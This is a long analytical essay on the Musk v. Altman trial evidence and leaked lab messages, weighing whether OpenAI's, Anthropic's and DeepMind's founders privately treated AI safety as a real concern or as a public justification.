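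A later line in the longer text that OpenAI published is more damaging. Brockman expected Musk to complain that the others had hidden that they still wanted a for-profit without him, and wrote that this story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI maintains that the preference was no secret and that nobody lied to Musk. But Brockman wrote "correctly", and the judge thought his entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive".

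Brockman also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and "pretty morally bankrupt". He testified that he meant removing Musk from the board. Molo accused him of inventing this explanation for the trial, until OpenAI's lawyers produced two more lines from the same entry, one of which reads "real decision is fire Elon". Lopatto and Field (2026) report the exchange, and Lopatto concluded that Brockman was telling the truth about what he meant. But between "steal the non-profit" and "morally bankrupt", Brockman had written "to convert to a b-corp without him", so he was thinking about the company's legal form as well as Musk's board seat.

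These passages bear on whether Brockman was honest with Musk, which is not the same as whether he cared about safety. Someone could mislead a co-founder about their organization's legal structure because he wanted to be rich or because he thought the co-founder was dangerous.

Brockman estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". So the lack of a for-profit company wasn't leaving OpenAI short of processors that month. This weakens the claim that the founders had no choice but to change its structure, at least in 2017, although they did expect to need $10 billion eventually, and it's sensible to change a company's structure before the money runs out. Elsewhere, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that it would be "nice to be making the billions".

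### Who should have put up his own money

In the same November entry, Brockman recounts a conversation with Zilis about how a nonprofit could raise billions. He writes that Musk wasn't going to risk his personal money because he wouldn't give up on Mars. Brockman then asks why not, if Musk "really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first" and change everything.

Musk, who has called AI potentially the biggest near-term threat to human existence, told OpenAI's founders in November 2015 to announce $1 billion in funding, partly to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He assured them, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* quotes his testimony that he contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms", less than 4 percent of that sum. In Brockman's notes of a late 2017 conversation,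 Musk complains that he hadn't expected to supply 70 percent of the cash and thought he would be "one piece", despite his 2015 promise to cover any shortfall.

Musk could believe in AGI and still refuse to fund OpenAI if he thought it would fail, as he did by early 2018. That explains his position in 2017 less well, when he was asking for majority ownership and, by OpenAI's account, said he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars.

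Molo later put much the same question to Brockman, whose stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion by May 2026, though he had never invested any of his own money in the company. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Molo asked why he hadn't given most of the stake to OpenAI's nonprofit, when he had once aimed for $1 billion. Lopatto heard only "weird non-answers". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026), Brockman testified that pay was "certainly secondary to the mission" and that when he got the stake, in 2018, nothing suggested OpenAI would ever succeed financially.

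The second point is a good defence against the charge that Brockman knew he was taking a fortune, but it doesn't explain why he has kept it. *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI* (Park, 2026) put his fortune at $25.5 billion in September. Few people would pass this test, and keeping money is compatible with caring about safety, but Brockman had used the same test to doubt what Musk believed.

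### Cases where safety and advantage conflict

Such cases are rare in the published letters. The safety team's objections to the coin offering might be one, but nobody recorded what they were. In late 2017 the founders refused to join Tesla, although Musk, according to Brockman's testimony, was offering a budget of a billion dollars a year. When discussing a plan to buy Cerebras through Tesla, they had said in "Honest Thoughts" that Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' return was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission". The same objection applies equally to a merger.

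Their refusal to join Tesla is some evidence that they cared about safety, because they gave up more money than they knew how to raise. But they could also have refused in order to keep their independence and the chance of owning a large part of an AI company. Their first choice in November was a B-corp with "appropriate control structure", which would also have had shareholders.

Sutskever said in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open for the sake of safety. Brockman testified about an early decision to withhold the technology behind OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2. OpenAI withheld it partly to keep a lead over DeepMind, which was working on a different game and "had nothing" yet. Safety and competitive advantage were both reasons for secrecy, so the case can't show which of them the founders would have sacrificed.

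The clearest conflict comes from Musk's farewell to OpenAI's staff in February 2018, when he told them that he saw no path to success there and would work on AGI at Tesla. Brockman testified that, during questions, Musk said he wouldn't work on safety at Tesla and would concentrate on catching up with DeepMind. TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) reports that Brockman remembered Musk explaining that there was "no purpose" in the sheep "dictating safety" if the wolves did not.

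The sheep are developers who take precautions, and the wolves are those who don't. Musk's argument, as Brockman reported it, is that precautions slow the sheep down, so a wolf builds AGI first and the precautions protect nobody. This is a reason to put winning before safety, but not to want money. Even someone very afraid of what the wolves would do could make this argument.

The argument makes some sense as a defense against misuse, because keeping AGI away from malicious developers helps even if the winner has done no safety research. But it fails if the danger is misalignment, since an AGI that nobody can control is just as deadly when well-meaning developers build it. Brockman had made this point to Musk a few weeks earlier, when he wrote that it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died.

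A second witness partly supports the account. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, was among the 50 to 60 employees present. He testified that Musk wanted to pursue AGI aggressively because he feared that another company would get there first and might misuse it (The American Bazaar, 2026). The argument makes the most sense as a response to that danger. When Achiam challenged him about the rush, Musk called him a jackass, by Achiam's account. Musk testified that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass" (Lopatto, 2026).

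Both witnesses work for the company Musk was suing and hold valuable stakes in it. Achiam has sold more than $10 million of his shares and still holds millions. They were recalling a speech from eight years before, and only Brockman gave the exact words about sheep and wolves. The lawyers had little room to explore what Musk had meant, because the judge had told them not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity (Fortune, 2026). The quarrel with Achiam is fairly well established, since Musk's version also includes the word "jackass", but the claim that Musk would do no safety work is less certain.

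OpenAI's remaining founders also set out an order of priorities. In the announcement he drafted in March 2019, Altman wrote that the company would concentrate on developing AI instead of commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make money "only once we've created safe AGI". He allowed for some income in the meantime, such as licensing, if it wasn't distracting. In May 2026 Brockman testified that OpenAI was 80 percent of the way to AGI, so by his estimate it had not yet arrived. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a memo by Brockman that December made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure, meaning that income counts for more the sooner it comes. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027. It may still want the revenue to pay for safe AGI, since Brockman put its computing bill at $50 billion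 a year, compared with $30 million in 2017. But it has reversed the order Altman proposed in 2019, and measuring itself by early revenue gives it a reason not to delay a product for safety.

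## Private records from later years and from other laboratories

The email archive nearly stops in March 2019, the month OpenAI announced its capped-profit company. After that, the founders' private writing consists mainly of a few text exchanges, a long complaint to OpenAI's board and some staff messages that leaked from Anthropic. Much of the other evidence is testimony or interviews about events from years earlier. Testimony can help establish what happened, but it is weaker evidence of what someone was thinking, because a witness who explains in 2026 why he acted in 2023 knows what is at stake.

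### Altman's texts to Musk

In September 2020 Musk wrote on social media that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which had just obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Altman texted him the next month that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", according to *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. He added that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get the money "with the least compromise", and that OpenAI had kept the right to release its own work.

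Musk answered that being hypocritical, or at least appearing to be, wasn't a winning approach, and that OpenAI should at least change its name. When he later sent a post criticising the licence, Altman told him that OpenAI had finally hired a full-time PR person.

Altman's case for the Microsoft deal is similar to the one Musk and Karpathy made in January 2018 for joining Tesla, which was that OpenAI couldn't compete with Google without far more money. Brockman replied in 2018 by warning about careless races. In the quoted texts from 2020, neither man mentions the danger of racing DeepMind or any other danger from AI.

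Musk remembered the exchange differently at the trial. In TechYes' *A Musk-Altman spat about Microsoft* (2026), which copies a live report by The Verge, he testifies that Altman contacted him immediately to say that OpenAI was still a nonprofit and sticking to its mission. The quoted parts of Altman's text are about DeepMind, money and Microsoft's rights. Altman may have given the reassurance by phone, since Musk had replied, "Yeah, we should talk."

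The next exchange began in October 2022, when Musk called OpenAI's valuation a "bait and switch". The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that Altman asked Zilis how to respond. She advised him not to text back immediately because it was unclear whether Musk was upset about stock, the OpenAI name or the company's direction. That evening Altman sent her the draft in which he wrote that the board could cancel all equity for safety. He also offered Musk equity again and said OpenAI had needed the capital.

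Altman sent the message within the next hour and a half. As quoted at the trial, it kept the offer and the need for capital but left out the clause about safety. Zilis had fallen asleep, so he apparently cut the clause without her advice.

The clause is hard to place on the five-step scale. It is a label because Altman doesn't say what could go wrong, but the power he describes is a severe rule, since investors and employees could lose everything they held. Perhaps he cut it because Musk was complaining about money and a legal detail wouldn't have calmed him. It's still strange to leave it out of a message to Musk, who had said he joined OpenAI because AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence.

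Altman did mention risk to OpenAI's directors that same month, but only in support of releasing a language model.

Musk's later texts have even less about safety. In December 2024 Zuckerberg told him that Meta had written to California's attorney general in support of his lawsuit. Two months later Musk asked Zuckerberg about "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others". Zuckerberg wanted to discuss it live, and Musk said he would call in the morning. Musk's company xAI and several investors then offered to buy all of OpenAI's assets.

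Zuckerberg was an odd partner for Musk to choose if Musk wanted OpenAI's technology in safer hands, because Zuckerberg had dismissed his fears about AI in 2016. Musk may have had a reason for the choice, but the two men arranged to discuss the bid by phone, so their messages may not record it.

### Sutskever's memo about Altman

In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent a 52-page memo about Altman to three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. He discussed it under oath on October 1, 2025, in testimony reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. On the memo's first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other. He testified that he had thought the right response was "termination".

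Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Sutskever had already told the directors his view of Altman when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots, so he included them in the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. He testified that he meant to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence".

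Most of the passages that the lawyers discussed with him are about honesty and management. In one, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and setting people against one another. Another is a remark that Brockman's previous employer, the payments company Stripe, had "essentially" fired him. (Both claims came from Murati, and Sutskever checked neither with the people involved.)

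One section does involve safety. It is on about the fourth page, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The DSB was the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release, and Jason was Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive and lawyer. The section concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a newer and cheaper version of GPT-4. As the heading suggests, Sutskever was accusing Altman of lying about a safety review. In the passages read to Sutskever, he didn't write that the model was dangerous or describe any harm it could do, so the section counts as a label on the five-step scale.

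Murati described what seems to be the same episode in her own deposition, which the jury saw on video in May 2026. She testified that Altman had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). A lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth when he said it, and she answered, "No."

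Sutskever relied on Murati for his memo's account of the event, so the memo and her testimony are not independent sources. He had not spoken to Kwon about it and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board in the end. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but admitted, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." The accusation therefore depends on Murati, who was at least describing a conversation she took part in.

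If she is right, the episode matters for safety even if GPT-4 Turbo was harmless. An executive who can misreport whether a release needs approval also holds the "second key" that Altman proposed in 2015. Sutskever didn't draw this connection in the quoted passages, and he may have thought the directors would see it themselves.

At the trial, Sutskever came closer to connecting Altman's honesty with safety. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) records his testimony that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted safe AGI among those goals. But he gave this reason two and a half years after writing the memo, and his wording implies that the same conduct would have hurt any ambitious project.

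The directors' stated reasons were also mostly about honesty. In November 2023 they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and listed Altman's honesty and candour alongside his resistance to oversight.

### The board's power in practice

Altman's firing also tested whether OpenAI's board could do anything as drastic as cancelling everyone's equity. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembers Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

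Her answer follows the same reasoning as Brockman's 2018 "better red than dead" email, that if OpenAI exists to make AGI safe, then under some conditions it should collapse rather than carry on. Sutskever testified that he could imagine such conditions in extreme hypothetical cases, but that at the time his answer was "definitely 'No'". He signed a letter supporting Altman's return and said he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

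Altman was back within days. Dismissing a chief executive is an ordinary power of a board, but the directors found that they could not make the dismissal last without risking the company. Cancelling the equity of every investor and employee would have provoked at least as much resistance. The clause Altman cut from his text to Musk described this legal power, which the board probably could not have used if investors and employees opposed it.

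During the same days, the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Reuters reported that Sutskever confirmed this and said he was "not excited" about it. The talks are the closest OpenAI is known to have come to the merger with a value-aligned organisation that Altman described in 2019. But the directors had just removed their chief executive, and their need for someone to run the company is enough to explain the talks.

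Sutskever has also changed his tone about who will control AGI since "Honest Thoughts". In 2025 he testified that, with very few exceptions, the person in charge of AGI would probably be very good at handling power, and that the choice would be like "choosing between different politicians". He thought it was very hard, though not impossible, for someone like a saint to end up in charge, but still "worth trying".

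### Amodei's notes from OpenAI

In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on documents including Sutskever's memos and a set of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Amodei's notes run to more than 200 pages, according to Tech Brew, while the whole email archive would fill about fifty.

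Two short reports on the investigation give different readings of the same papers. Tech Brew described a case that OpenAI had systematically abandoned its founding commitment to safety as it grew. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) emphasized honesty, and quoted Farrow and Marantz's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". A broken promise about safety would fit both descriptions. Semafor also reported that people close to Altman privately doubted whether he could be trusted not only to run a company but also to lead such a transformative technology.

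Amodei's notes matter here because safety was his job, unlike most of the people who wrote to Musk. He also made them while he was still at OpenAI, so his later rivalry with Altman can't fully explain what he recorded, though the two may already have been at odds. But Farrow and Marantz chose their quotations for an article about Altman, and would have had little reason to quote notes in which Amodei worked through an alignment problem. Nobody can estimate from the article how many such notes there are.

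### Amodei's messages to Anthropic's staff

Anthropic has long presented itself as the laboratory that puts safety first. In a July 2025 Slack message that leaked to WIRED, Amodei told employees that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an ethical reversal. This description had some basis, since CNBC had earlier reported that Anthropic declined Saudi money.

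Amodei acknowledged that the investment would enrich "dictators". Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* quotes him calling this "a real downside" that he was "not thrilled about". He added that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". Anthropic needed the capital to stay competitive. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, according to The American Bazaar.

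WIRED also reported that Amodei still opposed building large AI computing centres in the Gulf, because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to gain military dominance or put pressure on democracies. He thought taking Gulf money was less dangerous than building the centres there. He conceded that investors might gain some influence through the prospect of more money later, and proposed that Anthropic accept what it could get without granting them influence and refuse if they asked for it.

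Amodei is more explicit here than the OpenAI founders were in anything they wrote about a particular investor. He names a danger, admits that the deal makes it somewhat worse, and limits what he will give up for the money. The danger he names is misuse and concentration of power, rather than an AI system with the wrong aims.

Amodei's argument has two weak points. First, he assumes that the world is safer if Anthropic remains among the leading developers, which is the premise behind Altman's first email to Musk in 2015 and Sutskever's shopping list in 2017. Without that premise, the need for capital is only a business reason. Second, the limit depends on Anthropic turning down money in the future, when it may need the money more. This kind of need had already changed the company's position on Gulf money once, in the decision Amodei was announcing.

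A second message, from Amodei to his staff, leaked in March 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote the message on a Friday at the end of February. Within a few hours that day, President Trump posted that the federal government should remove all of Anthropic's services, the Secretary of Defense designated the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. In *Anthropic CEO’s Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise*, Peers called the message a "no-holds-barred memo" and joked that Amodei might hate Altman even more than Musk does.

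Amodei apologised publicly the following week. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that Amodei also confirmed the designation. According to TBPN Digest (2026), a technology news summary, he described the text as an unpolished Slack message in his usual informal style rather than a considered memo.

That excuse makes the message better evidence in one way, because people who write quickly to colleagues have less time to choose which motives to show. Amodei showed contempt for a competitor during a dispute about the misuse of AI, but that doesn't mean the dispute was really about the competitor. Anthropic had kept to its limits even though it lost government business as a result, which is the kind of sacrifice on the top step of the scale. However, the evidence for that sacrifice is what the company did, not what Amodei wrote to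 his staff.

Both messages also became public because someone leaked them to a reporter. People seldom leak messages that show their employer behaving as expected, so these two probably make Anthropic look more divided between safety and business than its ordinary internal writing would.

### DeepMind and Google

Hassabis's January 2016 email to Musk about openness is the best-known private writing by a DeepMind founder on the dangers of AI. Reporters have uncovered more about the founders' requests to Google than about their messages to one another.

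DeepMind's founders wanted outside control over their technology before OpenAI existed. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that DeepMind and Google had signed an agreement before Google bought the company in 2014. The agreement put any AGI that DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had also negotiated with Google for years for an independent legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks that spring. The founders had considered a structure that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI.

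If these reports are right, DeepMind's founders went further in private than OpenAI's did with the 2015 bylaw, which may never have taken effect. They got a signed agreement and kept asking for more from the company that owned DeepMind and paid for its research. Their persistence is also hard to reconcile with Musk's picture of Hassabis as someone who wanted one mind to rule the world.

Any power Google gave up had to go to someone else, and a less accountable DeepMind might have left Hassabis with more control. The founders' request counts as a safeguard against him only if the new board could overrule both Hassabis and Google. Zilis raised the same issue with Musk about his own control in 2017.

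The fullest account of Hassabis's thinking is Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby spent more than thirty hours in conversation with Hassabis and also interviewed others. That is enough time to press someone on inconsistencies, but Hassabis was speaking with knowledge of how the negotiations ended and how readers will judge him, so his recollections can't replace letters he wrote at the time.

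### What each kind of document has to explain

The table compares the founders' own writing, scored only on the passages that have become public. It omits DeepMind's agreement with Google because none of the founders' own words about it from that time are available.

| Record | Reader | Highest step | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's email, January 2016 | A rival's funder | Claim | Unspecified |
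| Altman's texts, October 2020 | A former partner | No mention | None |
| Altman's draft text, October 2022 | A former partner | Label, cut before sending | Unspecified |
| Altman's release proposal, October 2022 | OpenAI's board | Label | Unspecified |
| Sutskever's memo, 2023 | Independent directors | Label | Unspecified |
| Amodei's Gulf message, July 2025 | Anthropic's staff | Rule | Misuse, concentration of power |

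Anthropic's founder appears to reason about danger more than OpenAI's founders, who mostly don't, but the difference may partly reflect whom they were writing to. His message, which scores highest, is the only one addressed to a whole company, and a chief executive has to explain more to his staff than a founder does to his partner.

Anthropic's employees had not taken part in the decision about Gulf money. Many had presumably joined because of the company's stance on safety, and they could resign if they thought Amodei had abandoned it. He had to tell them what the danger was, why he was accepting some of it and where he would stop, so the length of his explanation is poor evidence of how much the danger affected his decision. Similarly, by Brockman's account, employees questioned Musk about safety at his farewell to OpenAI's staff in 2018, and he gave them an argument about sheep and wolves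 that he doesn't make in any of his published emails to the other founders.

Sutskever's memo had a narrower purpose. The directors wanted to know whether his accusations were true, and they could check a screenshot. They had the authority to dismiss a chief executive who lied to them, whatever they believed about AI. To dismiss Altman for endangering humanity, they would have had to agree on a forecast about AI that experts dispute. Sutskever would therefore have had good reason to write mainly about lying whether he feared for humanity or simply found Altman impossible to work with. The small amount of safety reasoning in the memo does little to show which was true.

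Partners usually need to explain the least in emails to each other, because they have talked before and can talk again. They explain more after an objection. Sutskever set out the hard-takeoff argument in 2016 after Hassabis had criticised OpenAI's openness, and Brockman wrote about the danger of a race in 2018 after Musk had told the founders they were failing.

In both 2020 and 2022, Altman had to justify OpenAI's course to Musk, who had accused it of abandoning its purpose and no longer trusted it. His silence about safety is therefore more significant than it would be in an email about salaries. In 2020 he cited DeepMind's lead and the need for billions of dollars. In 2022 he drafted a better answer, that the board could put safety ahead of every investor, but removed it.

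## The argument that safety was a public justification

Many readers of the founders' letters have concluded that safety was mainly a public justification. Critics rarely spell the argument out, but it comes to something like this:

1. Private letters show people's motives better than their public statements do.
2. The founders' private letters seldom contain reasoning about safety.
3. Where safety does come up, it often serves recruitment or reputation.
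4. In no recorded decision did the founders give up an advantage for the sake of safety.
5. So safety mainly justified choices that the founders made for other reasons.

The fifth statement could be false even if the other four are true. The argument is that the letters look the way they would if safety had been mostly a public justification, so its strength depends on how well other explanations fit the same letters. It also doesn't show what the founders believed, because a reason they gave to outsiders may or may not have motivated them.

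### Pretext, self-deception or weak concern

The harshest version of the argument is that safety was a deliberate pretext. On this view, the founders didn't believe AI was especially dangerous, or didn't care, and talked about danger to win over researchers, donors and the public. They would have had to coordinate this, so their private messages should include some discussion of what to tell whom. They should also express no worry about AI when they had nobody to impress.

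A second version of the argument holds that the founders deceived themselves. They believed what they said about safety, but partly because it justified what they already wanted to do. Sincere private letters are no evidence against this version. A sign of such self-deception would be that, whatever danger they considered, they concluded that they should build AGI themselves, quickly and with more money.

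The mildest version of this argument is that the founders did worry about safety but cared more about winning, control or money. They would then propose safeguards sincerely but drop any that began to seriously interfere with those goals.

Critics often conflate these versions of the accusation. A private email in which a founder worries about extinction would be strong evidence against deliberate pretext but compatible with self-deception or weak concern.

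### Drafting the launch announcement

The critics' best evidence comes from the weeks before OpenAI's launch. On November 22, 2015, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch post and asked what he thought of "that kind of messaging". According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman most wanted the post to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wanted to aim it more at the general public, because he saw "a lot of value" in having people root for OpenAI. He suggested ending the public version with a link to a longer, more technical one for recruiting.

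By December 8 Musk had changed his mind about the audience. He sent Altman a new opening, which he expected the press to quote most, and wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". He wasn't sure that Brockman "totally gets that". This was unfair, since Brockman had wanted to address researchers from the start.

In his three-paragraph opening, Musk first introduces OpenAI as a nonprofit that will advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, with no obligation to make money. He then promises to spread AI widely, so that its power is "not overly concentrated" and it "evolves toward the future desired by the sum of humanity". Finally, he admits that the pay is low and hopes that the goal and the structure matter most "to the best in the field".

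Altman replied an hour later with a version that changed only the middle paragraph. He kept the warning about concentrated power but cut the phrase about the future that humanity desires, which was the closest Musk had come to describing the alignment problem.

The founders wrote their mission statement as a job advertisement, since it ends with reasons for candidates to accept less money. It is weaker evidence about safety, because neither man's opening mentions that AI could be dangerous in itself. The only danger it describes is that a few people will control AI. If the founders had been exaggerating the danger to attract researchers, the mission statement was the obvious place to do it.

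Brockman made a similar argument to a prospective employee, in an email quoted in Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too*. He wrote that OpenAI did not want to turn anybody into a "quadrillion-dollar company or omnipotent surveillance state". He thought most people already saw the downsides of AI, "a la Terminator", but not the benefits, and wondered whether more films like *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his AI assistant, would help.

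As Altman remembers it, the recruiting pitch included even less about danger. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), he says the pitch was "just come build AGI", and that the idea was so heretical then that it put off 99 percent of people and left the talented, original thinkers. He was speaking about ten years later, while Musk was suing him for abandoning the mission, so he had a reason to remember a pitch that didn't include a mission. But his account fits the drafts fairly well.

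The third premise is therefore stronger for OpenAI's wider mission than for safety. Brockman did call the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" in a 2018 email that also dealt with safety, and Sutskever had earlier defended openness as useful for recruitment. In the same email, Brockman suggested a board member who he thought would bring outside credibility. She ran the Partnership on AI, an industry body that he said Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder". The founders saw a reputation for public spirit as something laboratories competed for, and assumed that their rivals did too.

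The mission could also bring in money. In September 2017 Altman told Zilis that Holden Karnofsky, a leader of effective altruism (a movement that looks for ways to do the most good), was irked by the plan for a for-profit company. Karnofsky had potentially offered a larger donation if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, and Altman mentioned $100 million.

### Birchall and the "noble cause"

On August 31, 2018, Altman sent Musk the terms for investing in OpenAI's planned for-profit arm. Zilis forwarded them to Jared Birchall, Musk's money manager. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* quotes Birchall's reply. He called the arrangement a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and thought it would be hard to "push a narrative" in which investors weren't focused on their returns. He was a "super fan" of making money by doing great things, but wasn't sure this fit "the whole 'noble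 cause for humanity, not doing it to make money' narrative".

Someone close to Musk privately calls the noble cause a narrative and asks whether people can still push it. This wording is very useful to critics who argue that safety was a public justification.

But Birchall was not a founder, and Musk had left the board six months earlier, so Birchall was commenting on someone else's company. His remark can be read at least as naturally as a sceptic's complaint that OpenAI's new structure didn't match what it said about itself. The account he had in mind was about money and didn't mention safety. The structure was also less straightforward than he thought. In the term sheet, OpenAI put its mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit and told investors it might never make one.

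In his covering email, Altman wrote that he would probably take no equity, because he wasn't "doing this for the money anyway" and liked being "completely unconflicted". He added that he might want some if OpenAI ended up building something valuable that wasn't AGI. Axios reported that at the trial, Musk's lawyers tried to undercut his claim to be unconflicted by pointing out that OpenAI did business with companies in which Altman had a financial stake, including the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion.

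### Who holds the view

Few prominent critics clearly allege that safety was a deliberate pretext. After the verdict, Axios described a growing public fear that the people racing to control AI are "driven less by humanity-saving ideals than by money, power and personal rivalries". That fear is about which motives are stronger, and it allows for some real concern about safety. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) had described the industry as having drifted a long way from its "altruistic origin story". This implies that the industry once held altruistic ideals, though the word "story" suggests some doubt that it did.

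Anthony Aguirre asked whether anybody believed that love of humanity was driving the founders, and answered, "It's power." But he also told Axios that the trial was another example of "the corrupting influence of large piles of money". Money can corrupt only people who had principles to begin with, so his two remarks support different versions of the argument.

Hayden Field, The Verge's senior AI reporter, took a harsher view in *Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people* (2026), calling the trial "ultimately a fight for control". She concluded that several of the industry's best-known figures are naive, if one judges them kindly, and otherwise "hypocrites" who care little about what their actions lead to. Her conclusion also leaves open whether their safety arguments were sincere, because naive people generally mean what they say.

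Karen Hao, a journalist who first reported from inside OpenAI in 2019, makes the fullest case for this argument. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, which justified conquest as a civilising mission. In the prologue, published separately as *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, she writes that AGI is now "largely rhetorical", an all-purpose excuse for OpenAI to pursue "ever more wealth and power". A review by PrometheusRoot quotes a later passage where she argues that the mission is vague enough to justify centralising "talent, capital, and resources however the centralizer wants".

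Both passages describe how the mission is useful to OpenAI, but neither shows that this is why the founders adopted it. Hao is more direct about motives in interviews. She told Big Think that Musk and Altman "already had an egotistical motive" when they founded OpenAI, because they wanted to dominate AI development in Google's place, and that they found "a really good story" to make this seem morally right.

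In the same interview, however, she says she changed her mind about the people who talk of AI as salvation or doom. She had thought their talk was "simply rhetoric", but then met people whose voices trembled as they spoke about AI killing their families. She says it was as if someone had made up myths about AI and "even the mythmakers themselves turned into fervent believers". Overall, she is therefore describing something closer to self-deception than to a plain lie.

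Musk has made the clearest accusation of pretext, against Altman. According to Legaltech Monitor (2024), his August 2024 complaint alleged that Altman won his money by "feigning shared concerns" about the existential dangers of AI. Fortune (2024) quotes his lawyers' claim that OpenAI's leaders had "intentionally courted and deceived Musk" by preying on those concerns. The lawyers were writing to win a lawsuit, and the jury decided the case on the filing deadline, so nobody ruled on whether Altman's concern was real.

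### Letters written to please Musk

Two notes from New Year's Day 2018, both among the trial exhibits, cast doubt on the first premise. Sutskever thanked Musk for pushing OpenAI to build custom hardware and called him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world". Brockman wrote that it was "an honor to work alongside you". Less than four months earlier, they had warned Musk that he could become a dictator, and in November 2017 Brockman had written in his journal that they wanted Musk out.

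They may have meant both the praise and the fear, but a reader who had only the New Year notes would badly misjudge the relationship. Private writing is better evidence of motive when the writer wants nothing from the reader, as in a journal, than when he is writing to a funder.

Altman made his early safety proposals, such as the "second key" for dangerous releases, in emails that the public was never meant to see, which seems to show that he meant them. But critics can reply that Musk was an important audience too, and that anyone who wanted his money had good reason to sound worried. In a chapter of *Empire of AI* reprinted as *Book excerpt*, Hao (2025) describes how Musk talked incessantly about existential risk after his quarrel with Larry Page. Musk told an MIT symposium that developing AI was "summoning the demon", and met publishers about writing a book on threats that could wipe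 out humanity.

This reply fits the letters of 2015 better than the later ones. If Altman and Brockman were using safety to keep Musk's support, they should have gone on using it while he was paying. But after September 2016, no published message from either of them to Musk states a danger from AI itself until Brockman's email of January 31, 2018. In 2022 Altman even deleted a sentence about safety before texting Musk. Musk's lawyers could answer that the founders needed the pretext only until he had committed himself. That is possible, but then the scarcity of safety reasoning in the later letters isn't evidence of pretext, and the second premise doesn't support this version of the argument.

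### The letter to Microsoft

The claim that safety was a deliberate pretext is hardest to reconcile with something Altman wrote before OpenAI existed. Field reports that in March 2015 Altman asked Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, to sign a letter that he and Musk were drafting to the US government. They wanted "a new regulatory agency for AI safety". Altman described the danger as "the biggest risk to the continued existence of humanity" that most people were ignoring.

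Altman lobbied the head of Microsoft for a regulator two months before he suggested a laboratory to Musk, so as far as is known he had no AI researchers to recruit. The regulator could later have restricted any laboratory he founded. He had also written on his blog in February that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Lobbying the head of Microsoft would have been an indirect way to impress Musk, though Altman may already have been trying to do so.

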